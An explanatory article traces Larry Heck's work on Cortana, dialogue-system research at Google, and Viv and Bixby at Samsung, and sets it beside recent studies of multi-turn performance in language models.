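# Larry Heck's work on Cortana, Google Assistant, Bixby and Viv

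## How did Larry Heck help start Cortana?

Larry Heck is a speech and language researcher who helped start Cortana, the virtual assistant that Microsoft released in 2014 and withdrew in 2023. A virtual assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks when asked by voice or text. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are better-known examples. Heck later led dialogue research at Google and ran Samsung's assistant, Bixby, in North America.

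Heck finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at Georgia Tech in 1991 and then spent about thirty years in industry. According to his Georgia Tech biography, he was a research engineer at SRI, a Californian research institute (1992–98), head of research and development at the speech company Nuance (1998–2005), vice president for search and advertising at Yahoo (2005–09), chief scientist for speech products and then distinguished engineer at Microsoft (2009–14), principal scientist at Google (2014–17) and senior vice president at Samsung (2017–21). He has been a professor at Georgia Tech since 2021. By the time he joined Microsoft, he had worked on both speech and web search, and the plan for Cortana relied on both.

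### How an assistant of the 2010s handled a request

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes the chain of components that handled a spoken phone request in 2014, such as "Book a table for two on Friday." A speech recogniser turned the sound into likely strings of words. A language-understanding component then assigned the words to a domain (a subject area the assistant could handle, here restaurants) and an intent (what the user wanted done, here booking a table). It also picked out the slots, which are the details the assistant needed to carry out the intent, in this case two people and Friday.

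The restaurant and the time are still missing. The assistant keeps a running record of the user's requests, the dialogue state, which lets it interpret "seven" in the next turn as a time rather than a larger party. The dialogue policy chooses what the assistant says or does next. In this state, it might ask for the time. Once every slot is full, it would check a database for free tables and place the booking. Engineers write some policies as rules by hand, while others are trained models, as *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) explains. Two final components put the chosen action into a sentence and speak it aloud.

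With this design, developers have to define the restaurant domain before anyone can book a table. They specify its intents, its slots, the ways people phrase things, and the link to a booking service. Little of that work carries over to another domain, such as refrigerator repair. Shum and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, rated these systems as excellent only in domains with well-defined schemas, which are fixed descriptions of what a user can ask for and with which details. When an assistant had no direct answer, it often fell back on a web search. Personal assistants made the problem much bigger, because people expected them to cover everything. Sarikaya, Crook and colleagues (2016), also from Microsoft, reported in *An Overview of End-to-End Language Understanding and Dialog Management* that the coverage and complexity of such assistants went far beyond those of earlier dialogue systems.

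### The plan of 2009

In April 2014, shortly before Cortana reached phones, Heck described its origins for Microsoft Research's *Anticipating More from Cortana*. He said that in 2009 he was working on a technology vision for personal assistants in the research and development team of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where he reported to Satya Nadella. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had recently asked Zig Serafin to unify the company's speech efforts. Serafin invited Heck to join him as chief scientist, and together they began to plan what became Cortana.

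In spring 2024 Heck told Georgia Tech's engineering magazine a version of the story that begins a little earlier. Nadella had asked him in early 2009 to write the long-range plan for Microsoft's search business, and Heck included a section headed "Conversational Search". Bill Gates had recently written an article on the same idea during one of his "Think Weeks", periodic retreats for reading and thinking, and Nadella encouraged Heck to contact him. Heck said this led him to join the speech team as chief scientist and start "Project Louise", which eventually became Cortana.

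Heck's 2014 and 2024 accounts agree on the year, the start in Nadella's search group and the move to the speech team. In 2014 he did not mention Gates, the "Conversational Search" section or the name Louise, and in 2024 he left out Serafin and Ballmer. The omissions mostly affect who gets credit. In the 2014 account, Cortana comes out of a reorganisation of Microsoft's speech work, and Heck and Serafin plan it together. In the 2024 account, it starts as an idea in a document that Heck wrote. Both could easily be true if the section came first and the detailed plan followed. But both rest on Heck's own word, given once in launch publicity and once to his university's magazine.

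The project shares its name with Louise, a telephone operator from Heck's father's youth. Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance, which helped recruit him to Georgia Tech, that he once had his father try an airline's voice-activated phone line. It failed miserably, and his father said the telephone had worked better in Gettysburg, South Dakota, in the 1930s. A caller there could crank the handle and tell Louise that the refrigerator was broken. She knew who could fix it, and she might also know that he was usually at the diner at that hour and try him there first. Heck concluded from the story that an assistant should reason as well as answer.

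He also thought the timing was good. In the mid-1990s he had worked at SRI on an office assistant with Adam Cheyer, later a co-founder of Siri, and hardly any of the parts worked well enough. Over dinner in 2010, they discussed why assistants were finally starting to work. They credited gradual gains in many components, particularly web search built on machine learning and the market in phone apps, rather than any single breakthrough.

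### What Heck's team built

Heck and Serafin set the long-range plan and hired people to build the first prototypes. Heck's team also recruited and trained several engineers with doctorates for the product team, according to Microsoft Research. Once that team was in place, Heck and his colleagues moved to Microsoft Research to work on the next generation of the technology. Near the end of the project, they helped with the product again through usability studies led by Geoff Zweig, a research manager. Zweig brought people in to use the prototype however they liked, and the researchers passed on what they learned to the product group. Heck gave no numbers from these studies and didn't name any feature that changed because of them.

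The prototypes are better documented, since Microsoft later published videos of them. In *Louise Personal Assistant (Windows Phone)*, Chinthakunta dates an early phone version to 2010 and names five people who made it under Heck's leadership. A television version from the same year accepted speech and gestures as input. In *Louise Personal Assistant (TV)*, Stifelman describes it as covering the whole internet through browsing and search, with much richer functions in "a handful of high-value domains". Windows Central's *New videos of 'Project Louise' reveal how Cortana could work* reported that a demonstration of the tablet version showed a restaurant booking.

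A few deep domains on top of ordinary web search made sense for a demonstration, but this limitation bothered Heck most. In 2014 he compared the assistants of the day to the web before search engines. In the mid-1990s, people browsed the popular Yahoo directory, which sorted sites into categories but became unwieldy as the web grew. Search engines replaced it because they could find pages that no one had filed. In Heck's view, assistants were still at the directory stage. They handled reminders, calendars and other common functions, but he thought they would have to extend to any information and any transaction.

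His team proposed getting there by learning from search. *Beyond voice recognition*, a 2014 description by Stolcke, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, including Heck, proposed using the enormous record of what people type into a search engine and then click on to extend Cortana from common "head" requests to the rare "tail". The comparison with search is good for finding information but weaker for transactions. A search engine can return ten links and let the user choose, whereas an assistant that books a table has to get the day right and needs a working connection to the restaurant. Click data helps the assistant understand the request but doesn't provide that connection.

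### Siri and the phone team

In an interview around the time he returned to Georgia Tech, Heck said that his group had not really been thinking of a mobile-first launch in Cortana's early days. Then Apple bought Siri and built it into the iPhone, and Microsoft came under a lot of business pressure to respond. He said this was partly why assistants had become tools that take commands from one person. His early team at Microsoft had been interested in software that learns by listening to people talk to each other, much as a child does at the dinner table.

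The remark needs qualifying because Louise was running on a Windows phone in 2010, a year before Apple launched Siri as a built-in feature of the iPhone 4S. Stifelman also mentions domains that the team had developed for the phone before it built the television version. The lab clearly already had phones in mind, so Siri probably changed what Microsoft would ship first and how soon.

People who worked on Windows Phone trace the start of Cortana to Siri and do not mention Heck. Sandeep Paruchuri, a product manager on Windows Phone, told the newsletter Big Bets in 2021 that his team had the idea just after the iPhone 4S came out with Siri in 2011, as Giret retells in *Steve Ballmer thought “Bingo” would have been a good name for Cortana*. The team found Siri too reactive because the user always had to ask, and they named Cortana after a character in the Halo video games who warns the hero of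 trouble ahead. Work began after the release of Windows Phone 8 in autumn 2012. That fits with Microsoft's *The Real Brains Behind Cortana* (2014), which described the assistant as two years in the making. In it, Marcus Ash, the group manager for Cortana, recalled that his colleagues had interviewed human personal assistants and concluded that a real assistant has to act before anyone asks.

The product group won over management with a "poster show" about how an assistant would change one imaginary customer's life, according to Dice's *Project Management Lessons from Building Microsoft's Cortana* (2021). The group drew up far more scenarios than it could build and cut many, including proactive transit alerts. It also added some new features by passing them off as bug fixes. Writers created the assistant's personality and jokes.

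A third participant, Bing architect Savas Parastatidis, connects the groups. He built a prototype called "Wicked" to show that existing Bing services could make up a personal assistant. Ron (2020), in *Bing architect and Cortana contributor Savas Parastatidis leaves Microsoft after nine years*, quotes his farewell post, which says that Ash's phone team approached Bing, executives gave the cloud services to Mike Calcagno, and Parastatidis worked out the architecture with him. Parastatidis added that he was "definitely not the first one" to demonstrate the idea. He would have known, because Microsoft's *Louise Personal Assistant (Windows Tablet)* lists him among the people who made that prototype in Heck's lab. At least one of Cortana's architects had therefore worked on Louise, which is better evidence of a link than anyone's memory of who had the idea first. It is much less clear how much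 of Louise's code or design went into the finished product.

Descriptions of Heck's role vary. The Georgia Research Alliance credits him with having "founded" Cortana, while his own web page lists him as "co-founder", with the date 2009. According to the notes to a podcast interview, *Larry Heck CEO of Viv Labs and SVP at Samsung Talks Bixby* (2019), he led Cortana's development for several years. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of moving to Microsoft Research once the product team was in place. "Co-founder" seems about right, provided it means that he and Serafin started the research and planning in 2009. Ash's and Calcagno's teams built the assistant that came on the phone sold in 2014.

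### Release and withdrawal

Microsoft presented Cortana in April 2014 as part of Windows Phone 8.1. Heck and the phone team both wanted it to anticipate what a user needs, and it did so in a modest way. If someone asked for the temperature every afternoon before leaving the office, Cortana was supposed to learn to offer it unprompted. With permission, it could read calendars and email, and warn Heck, who plays trumpet in a local orchestra, that a rehearsal had moved and now clashed with something else.

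Ash told Microsoft's interviewer that a shortage of data was one of the main early difficulties, because the software improved as more people used it. Windows Phone never had many users, which probably hurt Cortana technically as well as commercially. Microsoft later released versions for Windows 10, the iPhone and Android, but they did not make Cortana popular. Paruchuri blamed the company's own enthusiasm, saying that hundreds of product managers wanted a part in Cortana after its first release and that Microsoft put the name on anything to do with AI. Thurrott's *Bingo Was Almost Cortana’s Name-O* calls that explanation "curiously insular", and it does leave out competition from Google and Apple, which could build their assistants into phones that people already owned.

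Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014 and had backed Cortana from the beginning, gave up on it in stages. In 2019 he recast it as a background service that would not compete with Alexa or Google Assistant, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Kills Cortana in Windows*, and in 2021 Microsoft removed the iPhone and Android apps. In early 2023 he told the Financial Times that the assistants of that generation "were all dumb as a rock", as Bove (2023) reports in *‘They were all dumb as a rock’*. He said Cortana was supposed to be a new front end to a lot of information, which was more or less the hope behind "Conversational Search", but it "didn't work".

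Microsoft's official notice of June 2023 did not mention any fault in Cortana. It said the Windows app was ending because Windows and the Edge browser now had "increased AI capabilities", so users could get help with tasks, calendars and email in other ways. The notice gave the date as late 2023, Android Authority (2023) put the actual end in August, and Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana* now gives spring 2023. Microsoft directed people to a voice-control feature in Windows 11 for commands to the computer, and to Copilot for nearly everything else. Copilot is an assistant built on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Such a model can talk about subjects for which no developer has written out intents and slots. This provides much of the breadth Heck asked for in 2014, though booking a table still requires a connection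 to the restaurant. Microsoft removed Cortana from its Teams and Outlook phone apps in autumn 2023, but kept Outlook's voice search and a feature that read emails aloud until June 2024.

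## Why do dialogue systems that do well in tests fail with users?

Dialogue systems often score well because a typical test marks one request at a time, in wording close to the training examples. Users need the whole conversation to go right, and they may phrase requests in ways missing from the training data. Heck co-authored a critique of the field's favourite test in 2010, during the early work on Cortana. Later, at Google, he worked on two methods for training systems to complete entire conversations.

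### A test with error rates below 5%

Researchers had tested these systems for about two decades on ATIS, a collection of spoken requests for flight information. A system has to identify the intent of each request, such as finding a flight, and its slots, such as the departure and arrival cities. By 2010, researchers were reporting error rates below 5% on both tasks, which made the problem look nearly solved.

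In *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?*, Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck examined the remaining errors and found that the test set still contained many categories of request and many sequences that systems had not seen in training. An average score can hide this kind of failure. If 4% of the requests in a test are of unfamiliar kinds and a system gets every one of them wrong, it can still score 96%, but those requests will fail every time for the users who make them.

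The three authors thought ATIS was still useful for research, but they wanted larger collections of natural speech from more complex tasks. They also worried about over-tuning. When a whole field works on one test for years, researchers end up choosing models and features that suit that test, and the gains may not carry over to anything else.

Eight years later, ATIS was still the best-known test of its kind. Béchet and Raymond (2018), in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper*, noted that neural networks had improved results on it only to a limited extent, and that current systems still had an error rate of about 5%. They asked whether there was anything left to learn from those errors, and concluded that ATIS was too shallow to offer deep networks anything more of substance, a harsher verdict than the one in 2010. By then, a better score on ATIS was weak evidence that a system understood people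 better.

### Heck's role at Google

Heck led "an advanced Dialogue effort in Google Research" from 2014 to 2017, according to his own web page, *Larry P. Heck*. The notes to *Larry Heck CEO of Viv Labs and SVP at Samsung Talks Bixby* call the project Deep Dialogue and list him as research director. He ran a research team rather than the Google Assistant product.

It is hard to tell how much of the team's work reached the product. According to the podcast notes, it "was incorporated into Google Assistant", but the notes don't include a feature or a date. The Georgia Research Alliance more cautiously calls Deep Dialogue a longer-term research effort supporting the Assistant. Patent Leaderboard's *Larry Paul Heck* lists two patents that Google received in 2023. Heck shares the one on determining the state of a dialogue with an automated assistant with Abhinav Rastogi and Dilek Hakkani-Tür,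 and the one on finding slot values from descriptions of the slots with Ankur Bapna. The patents show that Google thought the methods were worth protecting, but companies patent many things they never ship. The team's published papers are a much better guide to what it did.

### Machines Talking To Machines

A developer who wants an assistant for a new task, such as booking a doctor's appointment, needs conversations about that task to train it, but there are none because the assistant doesn't exist yet. One common solution was to pay pairs of crowd workers (people who do small online jobs) to play the user and the assistant, and then to label everything they wrote. This was expensive, and the conversations might not include some situations the assistant would have to handle. Another solution was for the developer to write out the whole interaction by hand and try to anticipate every user.

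Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, proposed a method called Machines Talking To Machines, or M2M. The other authors were Gokhan Tür, Abhinav Rastogi, Ankur Bapna, Neha Nayak and Heck. M2M works as follows:

1. The developer provides a task schema, which is a list of the slots, and a connection to a database. For cinema tickets the slots are the theatre, film, date, time and number of people.
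2. The software draws up an imaginary user with a goal and a personality. The user might insist on one film or accept several, give every detail at once or one at a time, and be more or less willing to compromise. Some goals are impossible on purpose, because the database has nothing that matches.
3. A user bot with this goal talks to a system bot that follows general rules for searching a database and completing a transaction. They exchange codes for moves such as "inform" or "offer". The resulting sequence is an outline of a conversation, and a simple grammar turns each move into a stiff sentence.
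4. Crowd workers rewrite the outline in natural language. In one of the paper's examples, "Offer theatre is Cinemark 16 and time is 6pm" becomes "How about the 6pm show at Cinemark 16?" Two workers then check that each new sentence means the same as the old one. Most of the labels carry over from the outline, which removes the most expensive part of the older method.
5. A neural network trains on the finished conversations.

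The whole process can take less than eight hours. The team released 3,000 dialogues made this way, about buying cinema tickets and reserving restaurant tables.

The main weakness of M2M is that the user bot can only do what its programmers thought of. Shah and colleagues agree that people talking freely would produce interesting conversations that no developer expected, but argue that the primary aim for a consumer chatbot is "reliable coverage of critical user interactions". A ticket service must always be able to handle a user who changes the date, but it doesn't need to follow a discussion of the director. This is a good argument for a ticket service, but it is less convincing for a general assistant like the ones Heck had worked on, because people make all sorts of requests of such an assistant and it is much harder to predict which ones are critical.

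The paper evaluates the quality of the data. The M2M restaurant data had more distinct pairs of consecutive moves per turn than DSTC2, an established set of restaurant dialogues (0.26 against 0.10), and more varied wording. Crowd workers rated the user turns about 4.7 out of 5 for naturalness. These are sensible checks for a training set, but the paper reports no success rate for an assistant trained on it, with real or simulated users. It nevertheless says that such an assistant could go in front of users with "a guaranteed minimum task completion rate", but gives no figure for that minimum. The assistant was expected to go on learning from real users after release, and the paper calls crowdsourcing "an imperfect substitute" for this.

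### Small mistakes and unfamiliar states

As an intern at Google, Bing Liu worked with Gokhan Tür, Dilek Hakkani-Tür, Pararth Shah and Heck to test what happens when a trained system starts to hold its own conversations. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) describes this work.

An assistant that scores well on single turns can still make mistakes in many conversations. Suppose it handles each turn correctly 95% of the time and a booking takes eight turns, close to the average of 8.4 in the team's film dialogues. If the turns are independent, the chance of completing the booking without a mistake is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about one booking in three includes at least one mistake.

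Whether this matters depends on what the assistant does after the mistake. A human clerk who mishears "Friday" as "Saturday" apologises and carries on. Liu and colleagues argue that a trained system often can't, because it learned from conversations in which the assistant performed well, and these contain few mistakes to recover from. Once the system has recorded Saturday and the user objects, it is in a dialogue state it has rarely or never seen, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too. That move can lead to an even less familiar state. Liu and colleagues call these compounding errors. The 95% figure therefore holds only while the conversation resembles the ones the system learned from.

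Their remedy has three stages. The network first trains on 100,000 film-booking dialogues, which the team generated with bots and rewriting, much as in M2M. It then holds its own conversations, and after each turn a teacher corrects its record of what the user wants. The corrected conversations are added to the training data, so the network also learns from the situations its mistakes lead to. Correcting every turn takes a lot of work, so the last stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the system gets a score only at the end of a conversation. It gets 15 points for a completed booking and none for a failed one, minus one point for every turn.

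The team measured joint accuracy, which is how often the system had all five slots right at once. On a fixed set of test dialogues it was 84.57%. Accuracy on individual slots was much higher, from 91.86% for the film to 99.31% for the date. When the system had to hold the conversation itself, joint accuracy fell to 50.51%. After 500 correction sessions it rose to 67.47%, recovering about half of the loss.

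The 50.51% comes from interactive tests with a user simulator, a program that plays the part of a user, so it does not estimate how the system would do with the public. The same simulator took part in the correction and reinforcement stages, even though the paper's title refers to human teaching. The team had also given the simulator an extended set of phrasings, many of which the system had never seen. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar states, and the paper does not separate their effects. The two are probably connected, since a misunderstood phrase can easily start a chain of errors. However, the simulator typed its requests, so the tests left out the recognition errors that real speech would have added.

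The versions trained on corrections before reinforcement learning completed more tasks than the others, though their conversations were slightly longer. With reinforcement learning alone, the system was still failing nearly all its tasks after 10,000 simulated dialogues. When reinforcement learning came straight after the initial training, the system learned to handle easy bookings quickly but failed the harder ones.

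Human judges rated the system only at the end, and they never used it themselves. For each of three versions, crowd workers read 100 conversations between the system and the simulator and rated every system turn from 1 (frustrating) to 5 (the best way to help the user). The average rating was 3.99 after the initial training, 4.38 after 1,000 correction sessions, and 4.60 after both those sessions and reinforcement learning.

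The 3.99 is probably the most revealing of the three figures. That version did poorly at completing bookings, but people who read its conversations turn by turn rated it almost four out of five. Most turns in a failed booking are reasonable, so a rating averaged over turns will miss a single serious error, such as recording the wrong day.

### Do language models still have this problem?

Google has since retired the product that Deep Dialogue supported, at least on phones. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* that the company emailed users in August 2026 to say that it would start replacing the Assistant on 4 September with Gemini, which is built on a large language model. Li (2026) wrote in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* that Google had first planned the change for 2025. By the end of September,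 Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to switch back to the Assistant on any of three phones.

Language models have solved much of the problem that Heck and his colleagues found in ATIS. They are trained on so much text that they can usually handle unusual phrasing. In *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models*, Yang, Stolcke and Heck (2025) credit them with significantly better coverage and robustness in understanding requests and tracking the dialogue state. But the same outline lists self-play between bots and end-to-end training of dialogues under future directions, citing the 2018 papers, so Heck evidently expects further gains from both.

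Finishing a whole conversation remains much harder than answering one request. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,620 problems, each with a deliberately vague first request and two follow-ups. In one problem, the user asks when "a big game" is coming up, and the assistant has to find out that this means a Lakers game in October before it can look anything up. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of conversations.

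If the outcomes of the three requests were independent, a 69.6% success rate on each would mean that all three were resolved in about 34% of conversations. The actual figure is higher because successes and failures cluster in the same conversations. Early mistakes that spread, as Liu and colleagues described, could cause this clustering, but so could some problems being harder than others, and Gholami and colleagues can't tell which it is. Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second follow-ups, so its performance did not decline steadily. Some of the drop after the first request may come from the marking. The language model that judged each answer was given only the evidence from the current request, so it could penalise an assistant for correctly reusing information it had looked up earlier.

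A system can also still converse pleasantly without finishing the user's task. ToolTurns included a second set of ratings for dialogue quality, including consistency and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality but second to last on resolving requests. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on recovery from mistakes in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models tasks such as writing a function or a database query, with the details supplied either all at once or one at a time. Average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the details came gradually. The models' best attempts were only a little worse, but the results varied much more between attempts. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely on it even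 after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. A system from 2018 got lost when a conversation reached a state that was missing from its training data. Language models have been trained on almost every kind of situation and seem to get lost because they hold on to their own earlier answers, but the user's experience is much the same. The models tested were from early 2025, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

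Both of these studies used simulated users, as Liu and colleagues had, and there is now good evidence that such users can give misleading results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators playing the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, giving complete information early and seldom objecting to the assistant's mistakes, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulators based on more capable models were not reliably more realistic. The 2018 simulator was a different kind of program, with settings for how cooperative the user should be, so this result doesn't apply directly to it. It does suggest that the 39.8% in ToolTurns could be too high, although the marking problem could make it too low.

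Dialogue systems fail more often when users speak to them. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave 278 customer-service tasks to voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The systems completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks with clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, a text model that could reason before it answered, completed 85%. Mishearing explains only part of this gap, since a voice system also has to reply at once, without time to reason. But the tasks depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, and a system that gets one letter wrong may not find the customer's account.

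In 2010 Heck and his co-authors asked for more naturally spoken data, and he still doesn't have enough. In 2026 he told the Georgia Research Alliance that there are "not very good data sets out there" for the face-to-face conversations he now studies, and that his team is starting to collect and label its own.

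## What did Heck lead at Samsung and Viv Labs?

Heck joined Samsung in late 2017 to run its AI research in Silicon Valley, and by October 2019 he was chief executive of Viv Labs, the Samsung subsidiary behind Bixby. Viv's founders had designed its technology before he arrived, and one of them was still running the company when Samsung rebuilt Bixby on that technology in 2018. When Heck took over, the main job was to persuade people to use Bixby and to persuade outside companies to add services to it.

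### How Viv was meant to work

Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham founded Viv Labs in 2012. Kittlaus and Cheyer had earlier co-founded Siri. According to *Viv.ai and Developers*, by the research firm Forrester, the founders wanted any developer to be able to add a service to Viv, and the software would work out when to use it and what to combine it with. Siri was limited to what Apple's own developers had given it. Outside developers could add services to Amazon's Echo speaker, but they had to list the exact phrases that would trigger each one.

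To add a service to Viv, a developer describes concepts and actions. Concepts are kinds of things, such as a place, a time or a temperature. Actions take some concepts as input and produce others, so a forecast service takes a place and a time and produces a temperature. For each request, Viv identifies the result the user wants and looks for a chain of actions that produces it from the details in the request. It then writes that chain as a program and runs it.

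Kittlaus first showed this in public on 9 May 2016, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in New York. Digital Trends reported that he asked whether the temperature near the Golden Gate Bridge would be above 70°F after five o'clock two days later. Viv answered that it would not be that warm on Wednesday. According to *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed ‘Viv’ and It’s Scary Smart* (Darrow, 2016), speech software from Nuance, Heck's former employer, turned the question into text, and Viv then worked out the intent. Kittlaus said Viv had written a 44-step program in ten milliseconds to answer the question.

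Darrow does not list the 44 steps, but the question makes the main ones fairly clear. The program has to turn the bridge's name into a location that a weather service accepts. It has to work out which date the user means and what "after five" covers in the local time zone. Then it can fetch the forecast for those hours, compare it with 70 and display the answer. The weather service's developers don't need to know anything about bridges, and nobody has to foresee that a user will ask about one.

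Kittlaus also told Viv to send "Adam" $20 for drinks, and Viv made the payment through Venmo. Search data could not give Cortana this kind of connection to another service.

The design reduces the work of covering every domain because developers can reuse the same places and dates for weather, concerts or taxis, but someone still has to supply each service. Forrester pointed out that Viv's team and a few chosen partners had built the services in the demonstration. The demonstration was therefore good evidence that the program generator worked when the right services were available, but it gave no evidence that thousands of other companies would provide them.

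### When did Bixby start to use it?

Kittlaus expected to release developer tools that autumn and launch fully by the end of 2016, according to Robohub's *Paradigm shift from Siri to Viv* (2016). In October, Samsung (2016) announced that it was buying Viv Labs and that the founders would continue to run it independently. The price was about $215 million. Injong Rhee, then chief technology officer of Samsung's mobile business, told Reuters that Viv would allow "an open system" to which any outside company could add its services, according to Fortune's *Samsung Makes Big Move In Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

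Samsung launched Bixby on the Galaxy S8 the following spring, and many people assumed that it was Viv under a new name. Pressman (2017) wrote in *How Samsung’s Galaxy S8 Will Boost Its Bixby Digital Assistant* that Bixby was based on Viv's technology. In April a Samsung spokesperson told WIRED that the company had used "some of Viv", but could not say how much. In July, however, Rhee told the magazine that the current Bixby ran on Samsung's own software, which had been in development for several years, and that Viv's technology would come later. WIRED reported these conflicting accounts in *Samsung spent £167m on an Alexa rival* (2017). Rhee's account is more credible because he was in charge of the product and had little reason to play down an expensive purchase.

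Later events also support it. In October 2017 Samsung's *Bixby 2.0* (2017) announced a new version and a private test release for selected developers. Buyers first got the Viv-based Bixby on the Galaxy Note 9 in August 2018, more than two years after the New York demonstration. Roger Kibbe, who worked at Viv Labs promoting Bixby to developers, told Morelan in *Season 1, Episode 4* of Samsung's developer podcast that the original Bixby had mostly been for controlling the phone and that Samsung bought Viv to turn Bixby into a general assistant.

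At the Note 9 launch, a Samsung vice president asked for a ride to JFK airport, and Bixby quoted a fare of $49.11 and offered to order the car. When he asked for restaurants in New York, it listed French ones first because he liked French food. It also filled in his party size and a time from his earlier bookings, according to *Signs that Samsung Bixby 2.0 Will be Smarter*.

### Heck's posts and their dates

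Heck's web page gives a single range, 2017 to 2021, for his posts as chief executive of Viv Labs and senior vice president of Samsung, but those dates cannot apply to both. Samsung (2018) introduced him as its senior vice president of AI research in January 2018. Kittlaus was still chief executive of Viv Labs in November 2018, when VentureBeat's *Tech giants need developers to help imagine the future of assistants* quoted him in that role. Heck took over when Kittlaus left, according to *Adam Cheyer, Co-founder of Viv Labs the $200 Million Acquisition Behind Bixby* (2020), and appeared on stage as chief executive on 29 October 2019. He therefore became chief executive in the eleven months or so between those dates.

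In his first job at Samsung, Heck built up the company's research. Samsung had announced a new AI research centre in November 2017 and planned more laboratories in Canada, Britain and Russia. Georgia Tech credits him with creating the centres in Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

The extent of his later authority over Bixby is less clear. The notes to *Larry Heck CEO of Viv Labs and SVP at Samsung Talks Bixby* put him in charge of "all things Bixby", whereas Georgia Tech and Heck limit his role to North America. The narrower description is probably right. PhoneArena's *After the Bixby button, Samsung disables the Bixby chief* reported that Samsung had made another executive, Eui-Suk Chung, head of Bixby's development in October 2017. Two years later, Chung was still presenting Bixby's progress, at an event where Heck came on stage after him.

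### A goal for 2020

On 26 January 2018, about two months into the job, Heck published an editorial about Samsung's plans, *How Samsung is Ushering in a Consumer-centric AI World* (Heck, 2018). It argued that companies should design AI around the user rather than the device. His example was a rainy morning at home. The lights brighten gradually, suitable music starts, the coffee machine responds to the word "coffee", and the refrigerator suggests meals and offers to order the ingredients. For this to work, the devices need to share information about a person, and Heck proposed a common platform that would learn from how people used all of them.

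He also wrote that Samsung planned to put AI into all its connected devices by 2020. Samsung had announced this company policy earlier that month at the CES trade show. It sold almost half a billion connected devices a year, and according to Heck, more than a billion were in use.

Whether Samsung met the goal depends on what counts as having AI. By January 2019 Samsung (2019) was talking about making all its devices able to connect to the internet, which is an easier target. It also often described the 500 million or more devices it sold each year as "Bixby-ready". But VentureBeat's *In a blow to Bixby, Siri cofounder Adam Cheyer departs Samsung* (2020) explains that the phrase included devices that were only compatible with Bixby as well as those that ran it. In October 2019 Samsung counted 160 million devices with access to Bixby, less than a sixth of the number Heck had said were in use.

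The part of the plan that Heck cared about most, an assistant that follows the user between devices, was further behind. In May 2020 Kibbe said that developers could already build Bixby services for televisions, watches and refrigerators, but that the marketplace where users could find these services was open only on phones. He expected it to open on the other devices later that year. Samsung had announced a Bixby speaker, the Galaxy Home, in August 2018 and still wasn't selling it two years later. So by mid-2020 Samsung could claim success only on a loose definition of AI, and the home Heck had described in his editorial was still mostly a plan.

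### Capsules without enough users

Outside companies add services to Bixby through packages that Samsung calls capsules. Samsung made the tools for building capsules available to all developers in November 2018. At the time, Cheyer criticised Alexa and Google Assistant for making users name the outside service they wanted, as in "Alexa, tell iRobot Home to start cleaning". He told The Ambient that he thought this was why few people used such services (*Bixby is still around, and Samsung's got plans*).

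A year later, Heck and Cheyer presented two improvements at Samsung's developer conference, according to *Samsung Bixby Now on 160 Million Devices* (2019). The first addressed Cheyer's complaint. A user could just ask for a ride, and Bixby would suggest the Uber and Lyft capsules and offer to remember the choice. This worked in 14 categories, including news, recipes and translation.

The second was a set of templates that created a capsule from existing data. Cheyer uploaded a spreadsheet of basketball fixtures, and Bixby generated the code to answer questions about it. Heck told the audience that they could now make a capsule from any interesting source of data "without writing any code". The developer still had to supply examples of what users might ask and label the important words in them, which was much of the language work that had made it so slow to add domains to older assistants.

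Developers seem to have liked the tools. Julie Ask, in *Getting Chatty With Bixby (Samsung’s Intelligent Agent)*, reported after the 2019 conference that one of them called Samsung's support "fantastic". She and her colleagues at Forrester tried several capsules and found that Bixby could handle more complex requests than its rivals once a capsule was open. But to open one they had to name the service precisely, a requirement Cheyer had criticised in Alexa. Samsung had only just released the categories to developers, so these capsules probably did not use them yet.

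Few companies were building capsules. In a Forrester survey of consumer businesses, mostly in North America, 38% had a voice service on the market or in trials, but only 3% supported Bixby. Samsung announced at the same conference that its developer community had doubled. Chung said this had taken a year, while the recap by Samsung (2019) said six months. Neither gave the number of developers, so the community may still have been too small to produce many services.

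The 160 million devices were supposed to attract these companies, but that figure includes every device that supports Bixby, even if its owner never uses it. Galaxy phones also come with Google Assistant, so a company could reach their owners without making a capsule.

Figures for actual use were much lower. Samsung reported 10 million registered users in October 2017. The Ambient later called them "active" users, but many people register for things they never use again. In a 2019 survey that VentureBeat cites, 4% of American adults said they used Bixby on their phones, against 44% for Siri and 30% for Google Assistant. The most useful comparison, from June 2020, covers only Americans who owned a Samsung phone. Of these, 28.6% had used Bixby and 50.8% had used Google Assistant. The 28.6% includes people who tried Bixby once, so regular use was presumably lower.

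Viv's program generator needed many services to combine. With only a few, it could do little that an ordinary assistant couldn't. But companies had little reason to build capsules for an assistant that few people used, and people had little reason to switch until it had more. Heck inherited this problem, and better developer tools could solve only part of it.

### Departures and the new Bixby

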